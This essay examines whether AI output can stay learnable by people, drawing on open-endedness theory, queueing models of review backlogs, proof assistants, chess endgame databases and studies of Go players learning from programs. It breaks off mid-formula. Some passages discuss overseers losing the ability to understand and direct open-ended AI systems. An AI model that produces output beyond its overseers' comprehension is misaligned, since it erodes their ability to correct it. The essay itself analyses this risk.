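# Whether AI output can stay learnable by people as AI capability outpaces human comprehension

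## What it means to require that AI output be learnable by people

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing new things without settling into repetition. Biological evolution and human technology both have it. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in software, studied it first, and machine-learning researchers later took it up, hoping to build AI systems that never stop making discoveries. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked early on whether anyone could control such a system. Its designers choose its starting conditions and incentives, but what it eventually produces may be very far from both.

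A stream of new output is of little use to people who can't make sense of it. Some researchers therefore also require that people be able to learn from and come to understand what an AI system produces. This can be called the learnability requirement. AI systems now produce proofs, programs and designs faster than people read them, and often in a more abstract form than people are used to. Under these conditions, the requirement might merely slow progress, limit what anyone can achieve, or survive in name only.

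### The definition

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the most exact statement of the requirement. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which can be anything the system makes, such as moves in a game, proofs or programs. An observer O, who may be a person, a community or a machine, watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses the model to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t,T) scores the prediction, and a higher loss means a worse prediction. E[…] is the average over any randomness in the artifacts.

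The system shows novelty if:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

Freeze what the observer knows at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

A system's output is learnable by an observer if seeing more of its earlier artifacts always makes any given future artifact easier to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its output is both novel and learnable.

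Hughes and colleagues use two broken televisions to show why both novelty and learnability are needed. One shows uniform random noise. A viewer can gradually learn the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing is new. On the other, someone keeps switching to a new channel with arbitrary statistics. Every switch surprises the viewer, and the old channels don't help predict the next.

The loss also determines what counts as interesting. A research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and studies the method, so the student's loss scores the method. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others, and declare those novel and learnable.

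Prediction is an imperfect stand-in for understanding, since someone with a tide table can predict high tide very well without knowing anything about the moon. Hughes and colleagues offer a second version of learnability that comes somewhat closer to understanding, and they conjecture that it is equivalent to the prediction-based one under suitable conditions. In this version, the observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, and the system is learnable if a longer history lets the observer encode later artifacts in fewer bits. This is compression, which means restating a result in a much shorter form that keeps its content, so that a person can hold it in mind.

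### A reader whose memory fills up

Their example of a limit is a person who reads ever more complex articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Each article helps the reader understand later ones until the reader's memory is full. Then the reader starts to forget, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that each article introduces one new idea and uses every earlier one, so that article 10 uses ideas 1 to 10. A reader's loss on an article is the number of its ideas that the reader does not have in mind. The table shows the loss on article 10 for three readers.

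| Articles read so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited memory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Room for six ideas, oldest forgotten first | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Room for six, with ideas 1–3 merged into one rule after article 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The reader with unlimited memory meets the learnability condition at every step. The reader with room for six ideas meets it only up to article 6. After eight articles, this reader holds ideas 3 to 8 and lacks 1, 2, 9 and 10, so the loss is still 4, as it was after six. The condition requires the loss to fall at every step, so this reader no longer meets it. If so much depends on idea 1 that lacking it counts double, as with the forgotten derivative, the loss rises from 4 after six articles to 5 after seven.

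The third reader notices that ideas 1 to 3 are instances of a single rule. The rule takes one place in memory instead of three, so the loss falls again until the ninth article pushes out idea 4. Hughes and colleagues argue that technology as a whole likewise stays open-ended for humanity only because people compress knowledge into a form their collective memory can keep. In the toy example, compression moves the limit by two articles but does not remove it. It is an open question whether real knowledge behaves the same way, since a good theory can replace thousands of facts.

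### What the condition allows and what it rules out

The inequality sets no minimum rate at which the loss must fall, so a reader who gains a hundredth of an idea per article satisfies it. The notation also cannot represent unread work, because t counts both what the system has produced and what the observer has seen. An observer who falls behind has a smaller t, and each further artifact still helps. A growing backlog of results that no person yet understands therefore does not violate the condition.

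Such a definition can include a minimum speed. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) does this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a reward without knowing in advance how rewarding each action is. The paper defines the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that yields that reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its reward grow at least in proportion to time, so logarithmic growth is too slow to qualify.

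They also object to Hughes and colleagues because a sequence can be novel and learnable without the learner getting better at anything. With finitely many actions and noiseless rewards from a continuous range, a single try can yield infinite information in the technical sense, yet identifying the best of N actions never takes more than log N of information. The same applies to people, who can read a great deal without becoming any more able to act. But the learner in this theory is the agent itself, so its minimum learning speed has no bearing on how fast people must keep up.

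A full memory does breach the condition. Hughes and colleagues deal with this by giving the observer a time horizon and calling a system finitely open-ended if it passes up to that horizon. They also suggest a looser test, in which the chance that the loss fails to fall need only stay below some small number. This would allow an occasional lapse, but the reader with six places would still fail because their loss never falls after article 6.

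The choice of observer is the least constrained part of the definition. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them new and learn from them, and a superintelligent alien would understand them but see nothing new. People also differ in what they can learn. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the group's main example of a system that meets the definition for expert players, but an average player eventually can no longer learn from play of that kind.

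This makes "learnable by people" ambiguous unless it specifies which people and what help they have. If the reader with six places has an AI assistant that stores every idea and supplies it on request, the second row of the table becomes the same as the first, though the reader remembers no more than before. Under the definition, the observer can have this help or even be an AI system, and Hughes and colleagues suggest language models as possible judges of novelty and learnability.

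Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give a reason to resist. They hold that science aims at understanding that people share and pass on, and that understanding doesn't count towards this aim if it stays inside a system and can't be transferred to people. No single person has to grasp everything, since a community can divide the work, but the community must keep its skills and not come to depend wholly on a particular AI system. This suggests checking any "person helped by AI" by taking the assistant away and measuring the loss again. If it goes back to 4, the reader has learned nothing they can use without the assistant. The check is harsher than it looks, because many experts would also do badly without their books.

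### Why human observers come first

Hughes and colleagues' mathematical definition of open-endedness allows any observer, but for safety they require human ones. An AI system with a larger memory than ours might still find its own output learnable after people no longer could, so it could pass the test if its own judgement counted. People who oversee such a system need to understand, at least in part, the significance of what it makes. As the artifacts grow more complex, overseers lose that understanding and can no longer give informed direction. The system may then be unsafe, and it is no longer open-ended for its overseers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should be able "to bring human observers along with it". They propose automated tools that explain a system's behaviour, and designs whose goal is to teach.

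The argument is persuasive about oversight but fits the formal condition only loosely. The condition requires steady progress on every artifact, while overseers need only a partial understanding of what matters. They also need more than prediction, since a person might forecast a system's output well and miss the harm in it. Above all, they need to understand in time, and the inequality can hold even if people take ten years to learn what a deployed program does, which is too late to help whoever had to approve it.

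In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, a 2025 position paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopt the same definition and work out what it implies for risk. They assume that an observer who predicts an artifact with low loss gave it a high probability. Novelty then means that the system will later produce something the observer, given what they know today, considers less likely than anything produced up to that point. Someone who judges a system of scientific discovery safe this year has judged only the discoveries they could foresee, which may not include a recipe for a dangerous virus. A safety judgement therefore goes out of date as the system runs. Sheth and colleagues define safety as an ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the artifacts are new, and they call for continuous evaluation.

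They also consider speed, which the definition leaves out. They warn that open-ended systems can generate novelty faster than society can interpret and govern it, and claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma in which improving any two worsens the third. Their example is the AI agent software OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public registry of add-on skills. Without a slower project for comparison, this example illustrates a tension but cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. One of their proposed remedies is a complexity budget, which caps how much may change from one artifact to the next.

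### Results that arrive faster than people understand them

A simple model describes the problem of speed. Let a be the number of results that arrive each year and u the number that people come to understand each year. If a is larger than u, the backlog grows by a − u every year, and the share of results that anyone understands settles at u/a.

Suppose AI systems produce 1,200 results a year and people can learn 240. After one year, people understand 20% of the results and have 960 left to learn. If they take the results in order, they finish that first year's output at the end of year five. If output instead doubles every year while people still learn 240, there are 37,200 results after five years, of which people understand 1,200, or about 3%. If output keeps growing and uptake does not, that share tends to zero. People would reach the last of the 37,200 results 155 years after the first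 year began. Every result would still be learnable in principle, but most people now alive would not live to see the last one explained.

Queueing theory leads to the same conclusion in more detail. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models tasks that arrive at a rate λ, each needing m hours of human attention on average, at a team that can supply C hours per unit of time. The load is ρ = λm/C. At a load of 1 or more, waiting times grow without bound. Waits become long well before that, because the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 at a load of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Waits are longer still when tasks vary in how much attention they need. The paper considers office work that needs checking, such as legal files and code changes, and derives its result mathematically without measurements. Understanding a proof is slower and less regular than checking a file,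 so the formula is only a rough guide to how delays in human understanding grow with load.

The uptake rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that putting off the examination of AI output makes it harder later, because sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become difficult to reconstruct. On that account, a large backlog lowers u, which makes the backlog grow faster. Compression can raise u, since one new theory can clear hundreds of results from the backlog at once. Counting results is also a crude measure, because a trivial lemma counts as much as a major theorem, and people may be right to leave most lemmas unlearned.

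*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports on three teams that used AI tools under time pressure. All three independently described trouble taking in what the tools produced. One team member wrote, "No time to consume AI generated results". Another team switched the tools off while it designed its experiment, the one stage where a wrong output could not be undone. Three teams is a very small sample, and the paper offers the pattern as a candidate mechanism without claiming to have shown a cause.

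### Bottleneck, ceiling and pretext

When AI produces results faster than people come to understand them, the learnability requirement can turn out in three ways. It is a bottleneck if it delays results but loses none of them. Researchers could test for this by drawing old results at random from the backlog and giving competent people time and good teaching to learn them. If those people come to understand nearly all of the sample, the requirement has only delayed the results. If the requirement is a bottleneck, people should also understand a larger share of older results than of newer ones.

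The requirement is a ceiling if it rules out results that people could not learn however long they had. The sign of a ceiling is a loss that stays flat, like the 4s in the table, after more study, different teachers and several serious attempts at a shorter account. This finding is always provisional, because no one can tell whether a shorter account is impossible or has just not been found yet.

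The requirement becomes a pretext when someone invokes it, or claims to have met it, and no real understanding follows. According to Heidari and Mohseni, a community that understands a claim can explain it, defend it and contest it. One can therefore test whether the people who vouch for a result can state its assumptions and limits, predict a case they have not seen, and find a planted error, all without the system's help. Where an institution has held results back in the name of understanding, one can check whether anyone used the time to study them. Bartolucci and Vivo give a reason to expect empty approvals even from honest reviewers when they are overloaded. In their model, a congested reviewer rationally approves more drafts unchecked, because every hour spent on one delays all the others.

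People have proposed three responses, each acting on a different part of the model. The first, pacing results to human uptake, lowers a. This can remove a bottleneck, but it delays results and doesn't raise a ceiling. The second, teaching people with AI, raises u and might raise an apparent ceiling if the AI finds the compression that people missed. It helps only if it reduces the human time each result takes, which a fluent explanation may not do if it needs careful checking.

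The remaining response is to accept results that are verified but opaque. A check has shown that these results are correct or reliable without requiring anyone to understand why. The case for accepting them is strongest in medicine, where delay can lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni largely concede the point. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would let society use such a result, record it as verified and not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it. That is a much weaker demand than asking a system to produce only what people can learn. It limits what may count as understood but not what systems may produce, so the recorded backlog of unexplained results can keep growing.

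### How a proof assistant checks what nobody has read

In mathematics the independent check is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify other software. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the whole argument as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because it could have a bug. An error in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Bonn mathematician Floris van Doorn says that a single textbook page takes days or even weeks, even when the computer already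 has all the concepts. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, still asked for such a check in 2020 because nobody else knew his subject well enough to vouch for one of his proofs, and he had confirmation half a year later. The kernel can also check very long proofs. In November 2026 Lean confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to some 17 million lines. But the kernel checks only the theorem as it is written in the code, so a person still has to read that statement and confirm that it matches what mathematicians meant.

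## Chess endgame databases that play perfectly and explain nothing

Chess players have had verified but opaque results since the 1970s. An endgame database, or tablebase, covers every legal arrangement of a small set of pieces. For each one, it lists whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and usually how many moves the win takes. Anyone can download the databases for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A player can use them to find a best move in any of these positions, but they include no explanation of why the move is best.

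### Working backwards from checkmate

A program first lists every position that the chosen pieces can form. For king and queen against king, there are fewer than 37,200. Rotating or reflecting the board can always bring the lone king onto one of ten squares, and the other king then has at most 60 squares and the queen at most 62.

The program then gives each won position p a number d(p), which counts the single moves, by either side, that remain until mate. For White's wins the rules are:

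- If Black is in checkmate, d(p) = 0.
- If it is White's turn and some move leads to a numbered position, d(p) is 1 plus the lowest number White can reach.
- If it is Black's turn, Black can move, and every move leads to a numbered position, d(p) is 1 plus the highest number Black can reach.

Suppose White's king has just moved to c6 and Black's king is on c8. Black's king can only go to b8 or d8, and in either case White's queen mates at once. Both positions have the number 1, so the position before Black's move gets a 2. The position before White's king move gets a 3, because White had no faster mate.

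The program repeats this until no new position gets a number, then does the same for Black's wins. Every position still without a number is a draw. Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the databases for those positions before it starts.

The verdicts follow from the rules of chess alone. Each position's number of moves to mate is derived from a lower number, down to positions where anyone can see the mate. A second program can check the finished file to confirm that each number agrees with those one move away. A programming error could still introduce mistakes. Donald Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie tried at the Turing Institute in Glasgow to turn such databases into knowledge people could use. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), they wrote that the only way they knew to validate a database was to match it against another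 built from scratch.

The database contains no reasons for its moves. A chess teacher would explain that White wants to drive the lone king to the edge of the board, but in any won position the database shows only that the best move leads to a lower number.

### What people learned from the early databases

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, began building databases for his chess computer Belle in the mid-1970s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases*, he finished the five-piece databases in the mid-1980s with advice from the endgame expert John Roycroft.

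An early endgame database covered queen against rook. The side with the queen wins from nearly every position, and with perfect play it takes the rook or gives mate within 31 moves. That leaves at least 19 moves to spare under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The grandmaster Walter Browne twice tried to win this ending against the chess computer Belle, which defended from the database. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on the two games, reports that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves of the first. He won the second, which the notes date to 1978. The last 16 moves of that game repeatedly use zugzwang, in which a player who could hold the position by passing has to make a move that damages it. A person can remember a pattern like that and use it again. Two games by one grandmaster are thin evidence, but they suggest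 that a strong player could learn to beat the perfect defence.

In 1983 Thompson's database showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to give mate. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had proposed in 1851 that the knight's side could draw by taking up a certain defensive formation. The International Chess Federation responded to the database result in 1988 by raising its fifty-move limit to 75 for this ending and five others. Databases then revealed still longer wins, and in 1992 the federation went back to fifty moves for all endings.

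Roycroft tried to master the two-bishops ending by working at length with Thompson's database. He divided a sample win into five phases, and EG, the magazine he edited, published detailed descriptions of how to win. Michie and Hayes-Michie, who called him the world's foremost endgame scholar, report that a later test of his play showed at least partial mastery, but that he could not master the whole ending. The database gave him perfect answers on request, so he was not held back by a lack of correct information.

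Michie and Hayes-Michie next studied queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder for people. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win from the database and asked them to describe its main features, for instance by dividing it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. The researchers attributed the poor response to awe at the complexity. But the grandmasters could have had many other reasons not to reply, so the low response rate is weak evidence about whether anyone could understand the ending.

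But later work showed that an expert can, with enough effort, turn part of a database into something other players can study. Between 1995 and 2002 the grandmaster John Nunn published three books based on detailed analysis of databases, covering rook endings, minor-piece endings and endings without pawns.

### Wins that take more than 500 moves

The early endings have five pieces or fewer. At this size, each further piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred.

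| Pieces | Positions | Storage in the compact Syzygy format | Longest win found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | Mate in 262 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | Mate in 549 |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | About 2,000 TB (estimate) | 584 moves to a winning capture, a promotion or mate |

The eight-piece databases are still unfinished in 2026. In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas built a partial one, with about 1.3% of the positions, for the chess website Lichess. The 584-move win comes from a limited search by Bourzutschky in 2021. A seven-piece win that he and Yakov Konoval found in 2006 takes 517 moves, counted the same way. Researchers had expected the longest win to roughly double with each added piece, so either the search missed much longer wins or the growth has slowed.

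These wins don't look like human chess. In one 200-move mate, White doesn't move a pawn until move 119. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster understood these wins no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

### The human window and three criteria for machine learning

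A human player can't use a description of an ending if it requires too much memory, as a database does, or too much calculation, as the bare rules of chess do. Michie called the range between these extremes the human window, where a description is small enough to remember and quick enough to apply in one's head.

In 1988 Michie also proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong one, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as explicit rules. To meet the ultra-strong one, it must also teach those rules to a person, who must then do better than people who study the data alone. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, meets only the weak criterion. An endgame database doesn't learn from examples, but one can still test whether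 people play better after studying it, which is close to what Roycroft tested.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong criterion as a central aim for AI systems that do science, because it makes the value of an explanation testable by experiment. Different scientists may need different explanations, so an explanation has to suit its audience.

### Testing machine-made rules on people

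In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) worked out how to measure the ultra-strong criterion, which nobody had documented an attempt to test before. C(S,E) is the average accuracy with which people from a group S classify new cases after briefly studying a set of examples E. C(S,M(E)) is their accuracy after studying rules that a machine M learned from the same examples. The machine has taught them something if C(S,M(E)) is higher than C(S,E).

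The experiment used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which a pair of substances counted as "exothermic" if a chain of two links joined them. They tested 43 cognitive science students who knew logic programming. One group of 22 studied the examples, tried to write down the rule and answered seven questions. This group then saw Metagol's four rules and answered seven more. The other 21 did an unrelated task and then went straight to Metagol's rules.

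Only one of the 22 students found the rule unaided, and Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 right answers out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice on the first test can't explain most of the gain, because the students who had never taken it averaged 4.33, which was not statistically significantly different from 5.24.

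The result shows that people can use a rule they could not have found. It gives less reason to expect that they could learn the longest chess wins, because every student already knew the hidden concept, and it fitted into four lines. The session also lasted only about 20 minutes, so it could not show whether anyone remembered the rule a week later.

An earlier experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the human window. In it, 78 students received programs that defined family relations, with seven questions about each. They averaged about 6.2 right answers on "great-grandparent", which takes eight rules to write out in full, and 4.2 on "ancestor", which takes only four. The ancestor rules refer back to themselves, so a reader has to apply them repeatedly. A shorter description can therefore be harder to use, although the ancestor problem always came last, so tiredness may account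 for part of the difference.

The same experiment tested whether an extra concept makes a program easier to follow. Some versions defined a helper relation, "parent", which shortened the great-grandparent program considerably. The helper made no general difference. It gave a marginally significant benefit on that program, but only when the names were meaningless and the students had not yet tried to interpret them. Students who could give a program its correct everyday name did much better on all four problems. Recognising a concept may help people reason with it, or the students who could name the program may just have been the ones who understood it.

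A correct explanation can also do harm if it demands too much of the learner. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues gave machine-learned rules to people who were learning simple two-person games. They drew on cognitive science to define a "cognitive window", a set of limits on what an explanation may demand of a learner. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those given rules inside the window did significantly better, and those given rules outside it did significantly worse. Giving a chess player the full analysis of a long ending might therefore leave them playing worse than before.

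*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate work despite the similar title, reports that fluent explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to examine.

### Whether the ceiling is real

A counting argument makes it plausible that some truths have no short description. If each of N positions is either a win or a draw, there are 2ᴺ possible tables of results. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of at most k bits, and each describes only one table, so the fraction of tables with such a description is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹/2ᴺ. For 1,000 positions and 100 bits, that is less than 1 table in 2⁸⁹⁹.

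Chess tables are not picked at random, though, and they do have a very short description. The rules of chess and the backward procedure fit on a few pages and together determine all 424 trillion seven-piece verdicts. This description is far outside the human window because no person could carry out the calculation. The claim that chess has a ceiling can therefore only be that no description is at once short enough to remember, quick enough to apply at the board and accurate enough to win.

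Accuracy matters more as wins get longer. Suppose a rule of thumb gives a winning move 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error forfeits the win. A player who follows it completes a 71-move win about 49% of the time and a 549-move win about 0.4% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the figures are 93% and 58%. Real endings are more forgiving, since many errors only delay the win, as Browne's spare moves show. But a rule good enough for a textbook ending could still be nearly useless in the longest ones.

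The reply is that nobody has searched hard enough for the right concepts. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted computers to do the searching. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote a program called Cigol that invents new concepts when they shorten its rules. They gave it two illegal positions, each with the white king diagonally next to the black one and a white rook on h1. Cigol first proposed that any position with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 was illegal, which the user rejected. It then invented a relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, and prompted the user for a name, which the user gave as "adjacent".

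This was real progress, because nobody had given Cigol the idea of adjacency in advance. But every beginner has that idea, and Cigol needed a person to reject its bad guesses. When the researchers let the program accept all its own suggestions, it usually accepted false generalisations too. They had deliberately started with an easy problem, and in queen against two bishops they had got no further than the database and the three grandmasters' comments.

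Martin Možina, Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko brought human experts into the search in another way, with their method of argument-based machine learning. An expert explains why particular examples belong to a class, and the program uses those arguments when it forms its rules, which steers it towards concepts that experts already use. Muggleton and colleagues object that the method doesn't guarantee that users will understand the resulting rules, so it still needs to be tested on people. Researchers have since looked for teachable concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

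Queen against rook looks like a bottleneck, since Browne won at the second attempt. The two-bishop ending looks like a partial ceiling for one very capable scholar, and Nunn's books show that people could learn more from databases than the first attempts suggested. The 549-move mate is the best candidate for a true ceiling, but the searches described here never reached anything like it, so they do not show that an explanation a person could grasp is impossible.

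If this ceiling exists, it matters little to chess players. Lichess estimates that its partial database covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in games, although it holds only 1.3% of the positions. Most of what nobody understands therefore rarely comes up. Failing to compress a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a much greater loss.

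## What Go and chess players have learned from superhuman programs

Endgame databases give perfect answers, but only for positions with few pieces. Programs that play whole games of Go and chess are imperfect but far stronger than any person, and players have studied with them for years. Professional Go gives unusually clear evidence of what people learn from programs stronger than they are, because players record their games move by move and a strong program can grade every move, including those played long before such programs existed.

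In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

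### Grading 71 years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning there. To grade a move, they had the program KataGo choose its own best move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. They then gave the human move a score:

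decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 54% chance of winning and the player's move 51%, the player scores 97.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not previously recorded in the study's database. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 scores 50, and one whose first appears at move 20 scores 40. Scores tend to fall over time because, as more games are recorded, fewer new sequences remain to be found near the start.

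Decision quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. Novelty, which had been drifting downward, jumped at about the same time. The table shows the size of the change in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves before 2016. The figures follow from Shin and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for the player and for how far the game had gone.

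| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 points over the opening, since each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. That is a large advantage over an opponent who hasn't improved. Novel moves, which leave the known sequences, improved most. On average, they used to be about 0.6 points worse than players' other moves, and they are now about 0.1 points worse.

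Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made players more inventive, and whether being more inventive made them play better. Players who studied harder after 2016 might have improved in both respects. The study also compares only earlier and later games, so anything else that changed in professional Go in 2016 and 2017 could have produced the same pattern. The long flat stretch beforehand makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show what players did differently.

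KataGo is also the same kind of program as those the players studied, so players who learned to play the moves it favors would score better even where those moves were mistakes. The score therefore measures agreement with a program as well as skill, though this probably matters little while the programs are so much stronger than people.

### Whether players needed to see the evaluations

After AlphaGo's victory, players could study the moves it had made but could only guess at the plans behind them. Leela Zero, a free open-source program released on 25 October 2017, changed this. For any position, it shows candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and how it predicts the game will continue.

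Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, separated the effect of seeing AlphaGo's moves from the effect of having Leela Zero itself. They collected about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and used Leela Zero to calculate how much each move lowered the chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The average loss was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68. The loss hardly shrank during the 19 months when players had only AlphaGo's moves, but it shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release.

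Military service in South Korea provided the nearest thing to a control group in the research on Go. Men there have to serve for 18 to 24 months, which cut some players off from the new programs while their colleagues studied with them. Players with access improved once they could see the programs' evaluations, while those without access did not. The comparison may exaggerate what the programs contributed, because conscripts probably also lost practice time and strong opponents.

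Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a program's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero shows only numerical evaluations and sequences of moves, without reasons. An endgame database also attaches a number to every move, and John Roycroft could not master the two-bishops ending with one. Go players may have had more success because they needed only to become somewhat better at judging positions, while Roycroft needed a method that would carry him through a very long win. Players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, including those from their own games, whereas with AlphaGo they had only a limited set of games to study. We can't tell from the timing whether the evaluations mattered more than the freedom to choose positions.

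A smaller shortfall does not by itself prove that players have learned anything. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), the same kind of measure also detected cheating in a match between professionals, where a player had help from an AI program. A cheat's moves come close to the program's without any learning. Cheating is unlikely to explain an improvement across a whole profession, but memorising the program's moves might.

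### How much of the gain is memorised openings

Two studies give good reason to suspect memorisation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 professional moves and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and came with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. *Hybrid social learning* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, and suggests that players may copy the programs' solutions and pass them on.

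Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, which rules out the simplest kind of copying. But a player could also have memorised KataGo's second choice, or a move that another program preferred.

They then looked at moves 21 to 50 and found that quality rose there too. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so players can't have memorised the best reply to the whole position. But a new position can still contain familiar parts. A Go board has four corners, and players learn standard sequences for a single corner that they can use in many games.

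The strictest test included only the moves that players made just after their opponent departed from the program's line, when someone reciting a memorised sequence has to start thinking. These moves improved too. Players could have prepared for the most common departures, but preparing for all of them would require understanding a good deal about the position.

Copying doesn't explain the rise in novelty either. A sequence a player had learned from a program at home would count as new when it first appeared in a professional game. Shin and colleagues therefore added 600,000 moves from games between programs to their database, and dated them to just before superhuman AI arrived so that such sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

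These tests support the claim that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. Nobody can calculate from the published results how much of the improvement it accounts for, but the pattern within games suggests the share could be large. In the Korean data, the improvement came almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. From there to move 140, the players were no closer to the program than before AlphaGo, even though their moves around the middle of the game were among their weakest. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that these positions may be too complex, and too different from one game to the next, for players to learn new strategies from them.

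So Go players learned most where positions resemble each other and an idea from one game is useful in the next. Compression has partly succeeded there. For the middle of the game, either nobody has found a compressed form that people could use, or none exists.

### How to find a chess concept inside AlphaZero

Go players had to work out the programs' ideas for themselves, but researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds details of how the researchers tested the players.

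AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates the final result. The search uses these figures to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Inside the network, each layer turns the position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in two of these layers, one of which has a list of 16,384 numbers.

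They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these lists, which is a set of weights, one for each number. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position with the list z, they multiply each number by its weight and add up the results, which gives v·z. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in neural networks this way, but the method will miss any idea that a network stores in a more complicated form.

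To find concepts that nobody has labelled, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it explored and rejected. They look for the v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

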